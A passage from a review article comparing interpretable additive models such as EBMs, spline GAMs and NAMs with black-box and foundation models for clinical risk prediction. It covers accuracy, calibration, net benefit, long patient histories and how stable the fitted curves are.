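| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 (22) | 0.624 (8) | No |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.646 | 0.644 (26) | 0.646 (11) | Yes |

All five full-length nomograms passed, and none lost more than about 0.003. Calibration was imperfect before the conversion and generally no worse after it. There were 19% fewer deaths than the neural network predicted, and 15% fewer than its nomogram predicted. Every model ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients, and the conversion did not change this.

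The conversion was not needed to get a readable model, however. An EBM trained directly on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.647 and a spline GAM had 0.645, so both matched the best black box. A NAM did worse, at 0.615. The EBM had 42 terms, more than any of the nomograms, but the GAM had only 22 curves and no heat maps. PRiSM is therefore most useful to a hospital that already relies on a black box, or on a published score that it cannot retrain. Such a hospital would still have to test the nomogram separately, because the nomogram's predictions differ from the original model's. Pigot and colleagues have not yet tested whether using the nomogram changes doctors' decisions or helps patients.

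### What a trial can miss

Advocates of glass-box models can reply that a trial tests a model only under the care patients receive during the trial. If doctors see a pneumonia model's predictions but continue to send all asthmatic patients to intensive care, the trial finds no harm. That result no longer applies once the hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit.

London would answer that the hospital has changed the model's task and needs a new trial, just as a drug company does when it wants to sell a drug for a different disease. A trial in which the model decided admissions would expose asthmatic patients to the danger and could therefore detect it, but researchers might still overlook it. Suppose each arm has 5,000 patients, including 250 with asthma, and 10% of patients die under usual care. At the death rates assumed earlier for asthmatic patients, 5% in intensive care and 20%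 at home, sending them all home raises their deaths from about 12 to 50. Total deaths in that arm rise from about 500 to 538, and chance alone often produces a difference of 30. Comparing the asthmatic patients separately would make the harm obvious, and a graph of the asthma term would give researchers a reason to plan that comparison before sending anyone home.

A glass-box model still needs testing. Its curves describe past care and stay the same when care changes, so a hospital has to monitor it as closely as a black box. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that testing does not remove the need for explainability either, and that even rigorous clinical validation cannot by itself prevent people from losing control of a system.

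Few opaque models have the evidence that London asks for. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Trials are also slow and expensive, and hospitals cannot repeat one the size of the Swedish study for every software update or change in treatment. In the meantime, hospitals can check a readable model directly. If it is also as accurate as the black box, as in the heart-transplant data, London's main objection no longer applies, because choosing it does not leave patients worse off.

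## Accuracy on tables of clinical features

On the heart-transplant records, an EBM and a spline GAM ranked patients as accurately as the best black-box model. Results on other tables with a few dozen features per patient are mostly similar. The clearest exceptions are in intensive care, where black-box models are sometimes slightly more accurate, and even a small advantage can matter to a hospital that treats thousands of people.

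### Early comparisons

The table shows AUROCs from two studies that helped establish that additive models are accurate. These results are now mainly of historical interest because both studies came before tabular foundation models such as TabPFN.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (2015) | Intensive-care deaths, MIMIC-II (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.791 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
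| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Deep network | – | 0.832 |
| NAM | – | 0.830 |
| GAM from boosted trees | 0.854 | 0.835 |
| GA2M from boosted trees | 0.858 | – |

Caruana and colleagues tested the pneumonia models on a single set of 4,352 patients. If the death rate was the same there as in the full data, about 470 of them died. By a standard approximation, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.011, while the best and worst models are only 0.015 apart. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than these standard errors suggest, because all the models were tested on the same patients and an easy test set would have raised all their scores. It is good evidence that the additive models were not much worse than the others, but weak evidence that they were better.

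The MIMIC-II results come from Agarwal and colleagues, who averaged over five test sets. They call their measure the area under the precision-recall curve, but the numbers match AUROCs that other researchers have published for the same data. Boosted trees (XGBoost) scored 0.009 higher than the EBM, slightly more than the standard deviation of either score across the test sets. The unrestricted deep network did no better than the EBM, although it could combine all 17 features in any way.

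### Six clinical datasets

Chang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on ten datasets, six of them medical. They tuned each algorithm separately, trained it on 70% of the data and repeated the process five times. Their EBMs had no pairwise terms, while each tree in their XGBoost models could combine up to three features. The difference in accuracy between these two models therefore measures fairly directly how much interactions add. The table gives the AUROCs on the medical datasets.

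| Outcome | Patients | Features | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Heart disease | 457 | 11 | 0.869 | 0.855 | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| Death from pneumonia | 14,199 | 46 | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| Death in hospital (Support2) | 9,105 | 29 | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.820 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC-II) | 24,508 | 17 | 0.793 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
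| Death in intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 27,348 | 57 | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Average of the six | | | 0.847 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.862 |

Over all ten datasets, the EBM and XGBoost both averaged 0.866, and the random forest averaged 0.855. Most of the random forest's deficit comes from one dataset on reoffending, where it scored 0.674 and the EBM scored 0.743. On the medical data alone, the random forest has the highest average.

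The averages also don't show that the EBM did clearly worse than the random forest on MIMIC-II. The gap was 0.026, about three times the standard deviation of the EBM's score. On Support2 and MIMIC-III, the best black box was ahead by 0.011 and 0.008, close to the variation between runs. Pairwise terms might have recovered part of these losses. In the 2015 pneumonia study, adding ten pairs raised the AUROC by 0.003.

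On MIMIC-II, replacing the straight lines of logistic regression with the curves of a GAM raised the AUROC by 0.041, and letting the features interact freely, as a black box does, raised it by another 0.026. Curves accounted for about half of the total improvement on Support2 and about three quarters on MIMIC-III. On these data, a hospital that moves from logistic regression to a GAM would therefore get much, but not all, of the benefit of a black box.

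The choice of GAM algorithm affected accuracy much less. The four best, which included splines and two kinds of boosted trees, had average AUROCs within 0.002 of each other, although they fitted noticeably different curves.

### Pregnancy complications at other hospitals

All the results above come from internal validation. Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, tested EBMs at hospitals that had contributed no training data. They used records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States from 2016 to 2021. They split the hospitals so that the training and test groups both included hospitals at each of three levels of care, and the test group had about a quarter of the patients.

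The EBMs predicted four complications: severe maternal morbidity (which covers six dangerous events, including blood transfusion and hysterectomy), shoulder dystocia (the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth), preterm preeclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure that begins before 37 weeks), and antepartum stillbirth (the baby dies before labour). The models had between 29 and 56 features and ten pairwise terms.

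| Complication | Frequency | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe maternal morbidity | 1.5% | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Shoulder dystocia | 3.4% | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Preterm preeclampsia | 1.9% | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.749 | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| Antepartum stillbirth | 0.4% | 0.691 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.706 |
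| Average | | 0.713 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.722 |

The EBM had the highest average score, but its lead over XGBoost was far smaller than the uncertainty in the individual scores (0.010 to 0.019). No black-box model clearly outperformed the EBM on any of the four complications.

This was a moderate form of external validation. The test hospitals were in the same region, covered the same years and took part in the same quality-improvement programme, so they probably recorded data in similar ways. The models for shoulder dystocia also used the baby's actual birthweight, which doctors can only estimate beforehand, so they would probably perform worse in practice than the table shows. However, all five kinds of model had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair.

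### Comparisons by other researchers

Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is a co-author of all four studies described so far. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that researchers introducing a new model can unintentionally favour it when they compare it with others. Results from other groups are therefore especially useful, even though most of their datasets are not medical.

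The widest survey, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), covers 143 peer-reviewed papers that tested both kinds of model on the same real data, with 430 datasets in total. Neither kind was consistently better on the most common measures, including the AUROC. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, but this advantage shrank over time. Doohan and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effort put into building it, because many papers described their networks and data incompletely.

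In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models, including random forests, XGBoost and neural networks, on 20 datasets. They did their own tuning, with an extensive search for good settings that required 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. A black box can still be more accurate on a particular dataset, as the random forest was on MIMIC-II.

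According to Billa and colleagues, two GAMs, the EBM and the neural-network-based IGANN, offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability in that study. This comparison was not fully independent either, because Mathias Kraus worked on both IGANN and the study.

NAMs have a weaker record than EBMs. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that EBMs performed strongly, while NAMs were only marginally better than classical GAMs, and worse on some datasets. The NAM also did clearly worse than the EBM on the heart-transplant records, so accuracy is not a reason to choose a NAM for an ordinary table of patients.

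Billa and colleagues compared 16 combinations of interpretable method and task on 216 datasets. For numeric outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently among the best. For two-category outcomes, the usual kind in clinical risk prediction, no method was consistently best among those tested, which included logistic regression and simple decision trees. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as its size and the balance between the two outcomes, did not reliably predict which method would perform best. So a hospital has to fit both an EBM and logistic regression to find out whether the EBM is more accurate.

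### Recent black-box models

The best black-box models are now more accurate than those in the early studies. Jia and colleagues compared six models on small datasets with numeric outcomes and ranked them by average absolute error. TabPFN had the best average rank (1.63), followed by an EBM (2.26), XGBoost (3.30), linear regression (4.33) and a spline GAM (4.65).

This EBM used four interactions chosen with TabPFN, so its result was not independent of TabPFN. The datasets were all small, and none involved predicting a clinical event. However, TabPFN is no longer limited to small tables. TabPFN-2.5 supports up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features, enough for the pneumonia data. A study that claims an EBM is as accurate as the best black box should therefore compare it with a tabular foundation model as well as XGBoost.

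In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared CoGA2M, a new spline GA2M, with recent methods on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables with published results for about 30 other models. CoGA2M ranked 7th of 32 on datasets with two outcome categories and 11th of 29 on those with numeric outcomes. They did not tune its settings for each dataset, so it could probably do better.

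This result has limited relevance to medicine for two reasons. First, CoGA2M includes a term for every pair of features, which would produce 1,035 heat maps for the pneumonia data instead of ten, far too many for a doctor to check. Second, the classification ranking uses plain accuracy, the share of cases a model assigns to the correct category. If 11% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 89% accurate, so this measure is a poor guide to how well a model estimates risk.

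### Patients unlike those in the training data

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested whether a spline GA2M predicts unfamiliar cases better. For each dataset, they used a search algorithm to look for a region that a simple model could not predict after training on everything outside it. They then trained CoGA2M and LightGBM, a widely used version of boosted trees, on the data outside the region and tested them inside it. A clinical equivalent would be to train a model without patients who are both very old and very feverish, then test it on those patients.

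Compared with an ordinary test, the share of variance explained fell less for CoGA2M than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, for example, it fell by 0.19 for CoGA2M and 0.46 for LightGBM. The average difference in favour of CoGA2M was 0.25, but two datasets with very large differences raised it considerably, and the median was about 0.12.

Additivity is a plausible explanation. The training data may include many very old patients and many very feverish ones even if nobody is both. An additive model can learn separate curves for age and temperature from these patients and add the two contributions. A model that relies on combinations of features has no examples of this combination to learn from. But CoGA2M is smooth as well as additive, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these two properties, so an EBM, which has step-shaped curves,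 might not have the same advantage.

None of the 22 datasets was clinical, and all had numeric outcomes. Dimitriadis and colleagues had removed datasets on which both models failed completely in the unfamiliar region. Most importantly, the relation between features and outcome was the same inside and outside each region, so the experiment does not test what happens when a hospital changes its treatments.

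### What a small gap means for patients

Most of the AUROC differences above are between 0.01 and 0.03. A hypothetical hospital illustrates how such gaps could affect decisions. It has 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 will die without more intensive care, and it offers that care to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%.

The AUROC alone does not determine how many patients a model will flag correctly. The example therefore assumes that the log-odds scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who would die and one for those who would survive. If the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, then

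AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to d = 1.35, and 0.86 to d = 1.53. Because the threshold equals the overall death rate, a well-calibrated model puts the cut-off exactly halfway between the two centres. It flags a share Φ(d/2) of the patients who would die and wrongly flags a share 1 − Φ(d/2) of the survivors.

The last column of the table gives the net benefit, with each false alarm weighted at one ninth.

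| Model | Deaths flagged, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.83, well calibrated | 75 | 225 | 50 |
| AUROC 0.84, well calibrated | 76 | 217 | 52 |
| AUROC 0.86, well calibrated | 78 | 200 | 56 |
| AUROC 0.86, predicted odds half the true odds | 62 | 101 | 51 |

For every 1,000 patients, a model that scores 0.01 higher identifies about one more patient who would die and raises eight fewer false alarms. A model that scores 0.03 higher identifies about three more and raises 25 fewer false alarms. The random forest's lead over the EBM on MIMIC-II is similar to 0.03, which among 10,000 patients would mean identifying 27 more who would die and raising about 250 fewer false alarms. A hospital would need a good reason to give that up. It could reasonably accept a loss of 0.01 for a model that its doctors can check, particularly since a difference that small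 is often within the error of the test.

The number of deaths a model flags is an upper limit on the number it can help prevent. If intensive care saves one in three of the patients who need it, finding three more of them saves one life on average.

### Calibration

The model in the last row of the table has the highest AUROC, but its poor calibration cancels out the benefit of better ranking. It predicts a risk of 10% for patients whose true risk is 18%, so it misses many patients above the threshold and has a lower net benefit than a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.84. Recalibration could correct the predicted risks without changing the ranking, but only if someone checks the calibration first.

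Researchers often don't report calibration or clinical usefulness. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) reports that, in a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, 56 of 71 studies did not report calibration and only one reported clinical usefulness. The main comparisons for pneumonia and MIMIC-II also omit both, ranking the models by AUROC alone.

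The pregnancy study is more informative. Bosschieter and colleagues divided the test patients into ten groups for each complication and compared predicted with observed risks. Only the EBM and logistic regression were consistently well calibrated. XGBoost and random forests tended to be overconfident, most visibly for the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk of stillbirth. These patients are the most likely to receive extra monitoring, so errors in their predicted risks matter more than errors for low-risk patients. But stillbirth is the rarest outcome, with only 610 cases in the whole dataset, so the observed risk in each group is uncertain.

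This advantage of the EBM would not have shown up in the AUROCs, but it may not hold elsewhere. In the heart-transplant study, even logistic regression was imperfectly calibrated.

### Whether logistic regression would do as well

If black boxes are only slightly more accurate than GAMs, GAMs might also be only slightly more accurate than logistic regression. The 2019 review found no overall improvement in AUROC from machine learning over logistic regression across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Hu argues that clinical tables often suit logistic regression because they tend to have few patients, noisy measurements, a small set of features that doctors already know to be important, and a binary outcome.

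The review grouped many kinds of machine learning together, so it is not direct evidence against GAMs. Its results also depend on how well researchers built the logistic models. According to Hu, good practice includes checking whether continuous features have curved relations with the outcome and looking for interactions. A researcher who adds a squared term for temperature, or divides it into bands, has in effect built a GAM with curves chosen by hand. An EBM automates much of this work, so its advantage should be largest over a logistic model that uses only straight lines.

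The results above fit this explanation. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, the EBM outperformed logistic regression, which could fit only straight lines, by 0.041 on MIMIC-II and 0.027 on MIMIC-III. Both datasets come from intensive care, where many measurements are dangerous at both extremes. In the pregnancy study, the EBM was ahead by 0.032 for preeclampsia but only 0.002 for shoulder dystocia. Its curve for birthweight, the most important feature for shoulder dystocia, was close to a straight line over much of the normal range, so a flexible model offered less advantage.

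The number of patients also matters. Hu cites a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per feature as logistic regression to perform stably. With too few events, redeveloping the model on a new sample could give quite different predictions for the same patient. MIMIC-II has about 3,000 deaths for 17 features, or roughly 177 per feature. The heart disease dataset has about 19 cases per feature, and logistic regression had the highest AUROC on it among the models in the table.

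A spline GAM is a useful compromise for small datasets, because its roughness penalty can keep a curve close to a straight line. On the heart disease data, Chang and colleagues' spline GAM had an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.869 for logistic regression and 0.855 for the EBM. However, each test set had only about 70 patients and the scores varied by around 0.06 between runs, so the differences are too small to tell which of the three is best.

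## Accuracy on long patient histories

Additive models do well on tables with fewer than 60 features per patient, but someone must first extract those features from the record. The full record contains much more, and some neural networks can read it event by event, in order. An additive model needs a fixed list of features, so its accuracy depends partly on what that list leaves out.

### Turning a record into features

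A patient record is a list of dated events, and its length varies greatly between patients. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) uses EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of records from one institution. In one of the study's patient groups, the median patient had 43 diagnosis entries and 73 drug entries on 15 dates, but a quarter of patients had at least 97 diagnosis entries. Intensive care produces even more data. Hegselmann and colleagues started with 651 million time-stamped recordings under 6,496 headings. They reduced these to 169 variables, leaving out the clinical notes because the notes varied too much in quality.

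Gao and colleagues turned each history into a row of numbers as follows:

1. Replace each diagnosis and drug code with one of 388 broader groups, such as ischaemic heart disease or beta blockers.
2. Divide the history into the year before the prediction and everything earlier.
3. Count the entries for each group in each period, which gives 776 features.

A patient with three entries for ischaemic heart disease in the past year and one from five years ago gets counts of 3 and 1 for those two periods. The counts discard the exact diagnosis, the dates within each period and the order of events. Suppose two patients each had a gallbladder diagnosis and six painkiller prescriptions in the past year. One stopped taking painkillers after surgery, while the other started last month and needs more each week. Their counts are identical, although a doctor would worry more about the second patient. Grouping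 codes loses detail but can also help, because rare codes give a model few examples to learn from. It improved the count-based predictions on every task.

Hegselmann and colleagues summarised repeated measurements over time windows that matched how often staff took them. They used the last 4, 12 and 24 hours before discharge for frequent measurements, and the last 1, 3 and 7 days for rare ones. For procedures, they recorded the time since the last one. One such feature, the number of days since the patient last had a breathing tube, had the most important single-feature curve in the model they showed to clinicians. An additive model can therefore use timing if someone builds a feature for it.

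Data for time-series networks often needs preparation too. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) describes a common method of placing measurements on an hourly grid and filling the gaps with earlier values, later values or the population median. Over seven days, a blood test taken twice becomes 168 values, at least 166 filled in. Dropping measurements that were missing more than about 95% of the time improved these networks' predictions in intensive care but worsened them on long-term records, where doctors tend to order a rare test for a reason.

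### The readmission study

Caruana and colleagues ran an early test of an additive model on this scale, using it to predict 30-day readmission. They trained the model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013, of whom roughly 9% were readmitted. Each patient had 3,956 features, including test results, details of earlier stays and summaries of doctors' notes.

| Model | AUROC |
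|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.7671 |
| GAM | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.7833 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.7835 |

With this many patients, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.003, so the GA2M and the boosted trees were practically tied, and both were clearly better than logistic regression. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.031. Replacing the linear terms in logistic regression with curves raised its AUROC by 0.027, and adding pairwise terms made up almost all the remaining difference.

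This is strong evidence that additivity reduced accuracy very little on these features. However, all five models received the same summaries of the record, so the study could not show whether a model given the original events would have been more accurate.

### Counts against sequence models

Gao and colleagues addressed that question with eight prediction tasks, each with 2,328 to 3,864 hospital visits. They compared LightGBM and TabPFN, which were given the counts, with CLMBR, a transformer (a network that learns how the items in a sequence relate to each other) pretrained on other patients' records. They also tested a pipeline in which one language model summarises the record and a second text model predicts the outcome from the summary. The table shows AUROCs for the best version of each approach, using each patient's earliest eligible visit.

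| Outcome | Frequency | Counts | CLMBR | Language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 7 days or more | 24.9% | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 4.5% | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 8.2% | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 4.6% | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 14.3% | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 7.1% | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
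| High blood lipids | 12.7% | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 2.6% | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

Counts came first on five tasks and the pipeline on three, though the difference for intensive-care transfers was only 0.0004. The pipeline had the higher average, 0.787 against 0.781, because of its large lead on lupus. Only about 100 patients developed lupus, and the counts had the higher precision-recall area for that disease. The two approaches were about equally good, and CLMBR was usually behind.

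The pipeline used small language models from 2024, so a current model might do better. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier comparison that is now mainly of historical interest. In that comparison, GPT-4 had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.602 on data from two hospital systems, compared with 0.847 and 0.894 for boosted trees.

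*Cross-Representation Benchmarking* found a more mixed pattern. Its count-based model was XGBoost, and its tasks included two from intensive care in MIMIC-IV.

| Task | Best hourly-grid network | Counts | CLMBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 25 acute conditions (MIMIC-IV) | 0.700 | 0.848 | 0.782 |
| Readmission within 30 days (EHRSHOT) | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.691 |
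| Pancreatic cancer within a year (EHRSHOT) | 0.636 | 0.781 | 0.706 |

CLMBR's lead of 0.027 on deaths in intensive care is large enough to matter to a hospital. With only 16 training examples, CLMBR outperformed the count-based approach on three of the four tasks, since it had already learned from other patients. On readmission, however, it scored 0.736 with 16 examples but only 0.691 with the full training set. More data should not make a model worse, so the full-data figure probably understates what CLMBR can do.

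### Larger foundation models

Both benchmarks used a fairly small pretrained model, and EHRSHOT has only a few thousand patients. Larger EHR foundation models, which are pretrained on many patients' records and then adapted to particular tasks, have done better. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) tested models with 160 million to 2.4 billion parameters on US records. For six cancers and acute coronary syndrome, the largest model's AUROC exceeded that of the better of XGBoost and LightGBM by 0.034 to 0.188. For bladder cancer, AUROC rose with model size from 0.882 to 0.896 and then 0.911, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost.

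The widest gaps may partly reflect weak baselines. For lung cancer, XGBoost scored 0.705 and LightGBM 0.873. The two algorithms are similar, so such a large difference suggests that at least one was poorly tuned or used different inputs. But even the smallest gap, for breast cancer, is larger than most of the differences between models on small tabular datasets.

*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) also favours pretrained models. One of them, MOTOR, predicted several cancers three years ahead better than XGBoost predicted them one year ahead. This was still true for breast, colorectal, lung, pancreatic and liver cancer after the researchers gave XGBoost more kinds of data. Models using counts seem competitive in studies of a few thousand patients, but these results suggest they can fall well behind a large pretrained model.

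### What the evidence implies for additive models

None of these comparisons with pretrained models included an EBM or a NAM. The count-based models were boosted trees and TabPFN, which can combine features freely, whereas a GA2M can combine features only in the pairs it includes. The results therefore do not show how well an additive model would do on the same counts.

Boosted trees trained on counts sometimes match the accuracy of sequence models, and additive models sometimes match boosted trees on the same counts. The case for additive models on long records combines these two findings, but they come from different patients and outcomes, and small losses of accuracy at each step could add up. No study has yet directly compared an EBM or NAM with a large EHR foundation model on the same patients.

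Some indirect evidence suggests that GAMs may predict well from long patient histories. A linear model is a GAM whose curves are straight lines, so a well-fitted GAM with enough data should do at least as well. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a linear model fitted with LASSO performed about as well as XGBoost on records shared between healthcare providers. The researchers still chose XGBoost, partly because SHAP could explain its predictions, although a linear model's weights can be read directly. In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021), an algorithm learned how to summarise each measurement, and logistic regression on those summaries predicted deaths in hospital about as well as a recurrent network, which reads a time series one step at a time.

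In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026), however, LightGBM outperformed logistic regression, scoring 0.741 against at most 0.716. Adding information from a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of related concepts, raised LightGBM's score by 0.028 but lowered logistic regression's. The best features for boosted trees may therefore not be the best for a simpler model. The study did not test an EBM.

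### Studies that include an additive model

Hegselmann and colleagues compared an EBM with a recurrent network that took the raw time series as input. Both models predicted whether patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it, using data from 15,589 stays. The EBM had an AUROC of 0.680 and the network 0.594. Boosted trees with all 1,423 features had an AUROC of 0.665, within the error of the EBM's result.

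The network's poor result is weak evidence against sequence models in general. Only 891 stays ended in readmission or death, too few to train a network well from scratch, and the network did worse than an ordinary severity score (0.607). It also had no pretraining, the main advantage of newer models. On MIMIC-IV, the researchers retrained the EBM, which scored 0.760, and boosted trees, which scored 0.772, but they did not test the network. In the survival studies of Ketenci and colleagues, additive models did slightly worse than the best deep model on records of patients with kidney disease.

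The largest recent study is *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* by Habbous, Austin and colleagues (2026). They predicted death within a year for 12,080,801 adults in Ontario, of whom 1.0% died. They reduced up to three years of records to age, sex, indicators for diseases and types of care, a score for daily living and visit counts.

| Model | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Average calibration error |
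|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.256 | 0.22 points |
| EBM, 50 rounds, no pairs | 0.926 | 0.230 | 0.59 points |
| EBM, 1,000 rounds, 20 pairs | 0.931 | 0.268 | 0.08 points |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.933 | 0.281 | 0.03 points |

The last column is in percentage points of risk. The longer-trained EBM came close to CatBoost on every measure, but the remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test set had more than 3.6 million people. The EBM with 50 rounds did poorly mainly because training stopped too early. At its learning rate of 0.01, 50 steps take a curve only about 40% of the way to its final shape (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Researchers who stopped at 50 rounds could wrongly conclude that additive models are inaccurate.

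Habbous and colleagues selected the features from existing risk scores and medical knowledge. They considered using every diagnosis, procedure, billing code and test result instead, but that would have produced thousands of features and required more computing power than they had. Their study is therefore evidence for using EBMs on a well-chosen summary of a long record, but not on the whole record.

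### Thousands of terms

An EBM normally keeps at least one term for every feature, so a detailed summary of the record produces a very large model. The readmission model had 4,456 terms for 3,956 features. Hegselmann's team spent about three minutes on each graph when checking their model. At that rate, the readmission model would take about 223 hours to check, or more than five working weeks.

Caruana and colleagues instead interpret the model one patient at a time, and say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, they show the six terms that raised the risk most. The first four were the patient's total inpatient visits and inpatient visits in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together, these four terms added 1.11 to the log-odds, which tripled the odds.

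Even six terms explain only part of the rise in risk. The log-odds rose by 4.95, from −2.32 at a typical risk of 8.9% to about 2.63 at a risk of 93%. The six terms add up to 1.49, so about 70% of the net rise came from terms that were not displayed.

Listing only the terms that raise a patient's risk also makes dangerous patterns harder to find. The list would never include a term like the one for asthma in the pneumonia model, because that term lowers the predicted risk. Developers can instead sort terms across the whole model, for example by the largest contribution each makes for any patient. This finds rare but dangerous terms better than sorting by average importance, which is low for a condition that few patients have.

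Another solution is to remove terms. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, fit an EBM, multiply each finished curve or heat map fⱼ by a weight βⱼ, and choose the weights with LASSO. For a numeric outcome, they minimise

Σ (y − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first sum runs over the patients. As in PRiSM, the penalty removes weak terms. The paper recommends forbidding negative weights, because a negative weight would turn a curve upside down.

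They tested this on 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS, using 369 features to predict how quickly the disease would progress. The method cut the model from 379 terms to 19 with little change in error. They chose λ on the same test patients used to measure that error, so the result may be slightly optimistic. The smaller model is also harder to read than one would expect from 19 terms. It kept all ten heat maps, each of which involves the time since the disease began, but dropped that feature's own curve, so a reader has to combine all ten to understand how time since onset affects the prediction.

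Hegselmann and colleagues cut their EBM from 1,423 curves to 80 before showing it to clinicians. The AUROC rose from 0.652 to 0.681 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.151 to 0.130, but both changes were small compared with the variation between runs. They warn that automatic selection may have removed important confounders, which are features related to both the outcome and other features in the model. Clinicians could not detect this from the remaining graphs.

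When an additive model is so large that doctors can read it only one patient at a time, a black box can offer them a similar-looking explanation of each prediction. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows a hypothetical patient's record with each code shaded by its estimated influence on a predicted risk of 60%. The additive model's contributions are still exact, but before the model is used, its developers can check for dangerous patterns only in the graphs they have time to read.

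## Whether the curves reflect the data or the algorithm

The graphs of an additive model show exactly what that model computes, but not whether another model, equally accurate on the same patients, would have different graphs. Sceptics focus on this limitation. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* argues that researchers often present fitted curves as facts about the world, although very different curves can predict equally well, and it urges caution in calling such models suitable for safety-critical use. A doctor who sees predicted risk jump at a certain blood pressure needs to know whether the jump comes from the patients or from the fitting method.

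### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chang and colleagues compared the accuracy and curves of nine kinds of GAM. The curves differed most clearly for race in the COMPAS data, which record whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. Three of the models had AUROCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One of them, the greedy version of the EBM, had an almost flat curve for race, which suggests that race hardly matters. The other two, a spline GAM and a fused LASSO additive model (FLAM), showed a clear effect. FLAM gives each value of a feature its own height and penalises differences between neighbouring values, so its curves are mostly flat with occasional steps.

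Predicted risk rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model but did not change with it in FLAM. An auditor who saw only one of the three models could reach a confident conclusion about race or length of stay that another model would contradict.

A greedy algorithm would be expected to produce a flat race curve, and its predictions can still differ by race through correlated features. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread credit widely, since these are more likely to reveal a bias that people can then investigate. They also found that the greedy model fitted some small groups worse. Its loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did better for the 11 Native American defendants. In medicine, a greedy model could similarly leave the curve for a rare disease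 flat because the disease affects too few patients to change the overall accuracy.

These results come from an EBM that cycled through the features. Current EBMs take mostly greedy steps by default, so their curves may be closer to those of the greedy version.

### Missing values and the dip at 332

The best-known disagreement between models on clinical data is about the PF ratio, a measure of blood oxygenation, in MIMIC-II. Researchers had replaced its missing values with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM both show a sharp fall in risk at that value. The spline GAM, whose AUROC was only 0.006 lower, instead bends the curve downwards between about 300 and 600, and so underestimates the risk of patients whose ratio really was in that range.

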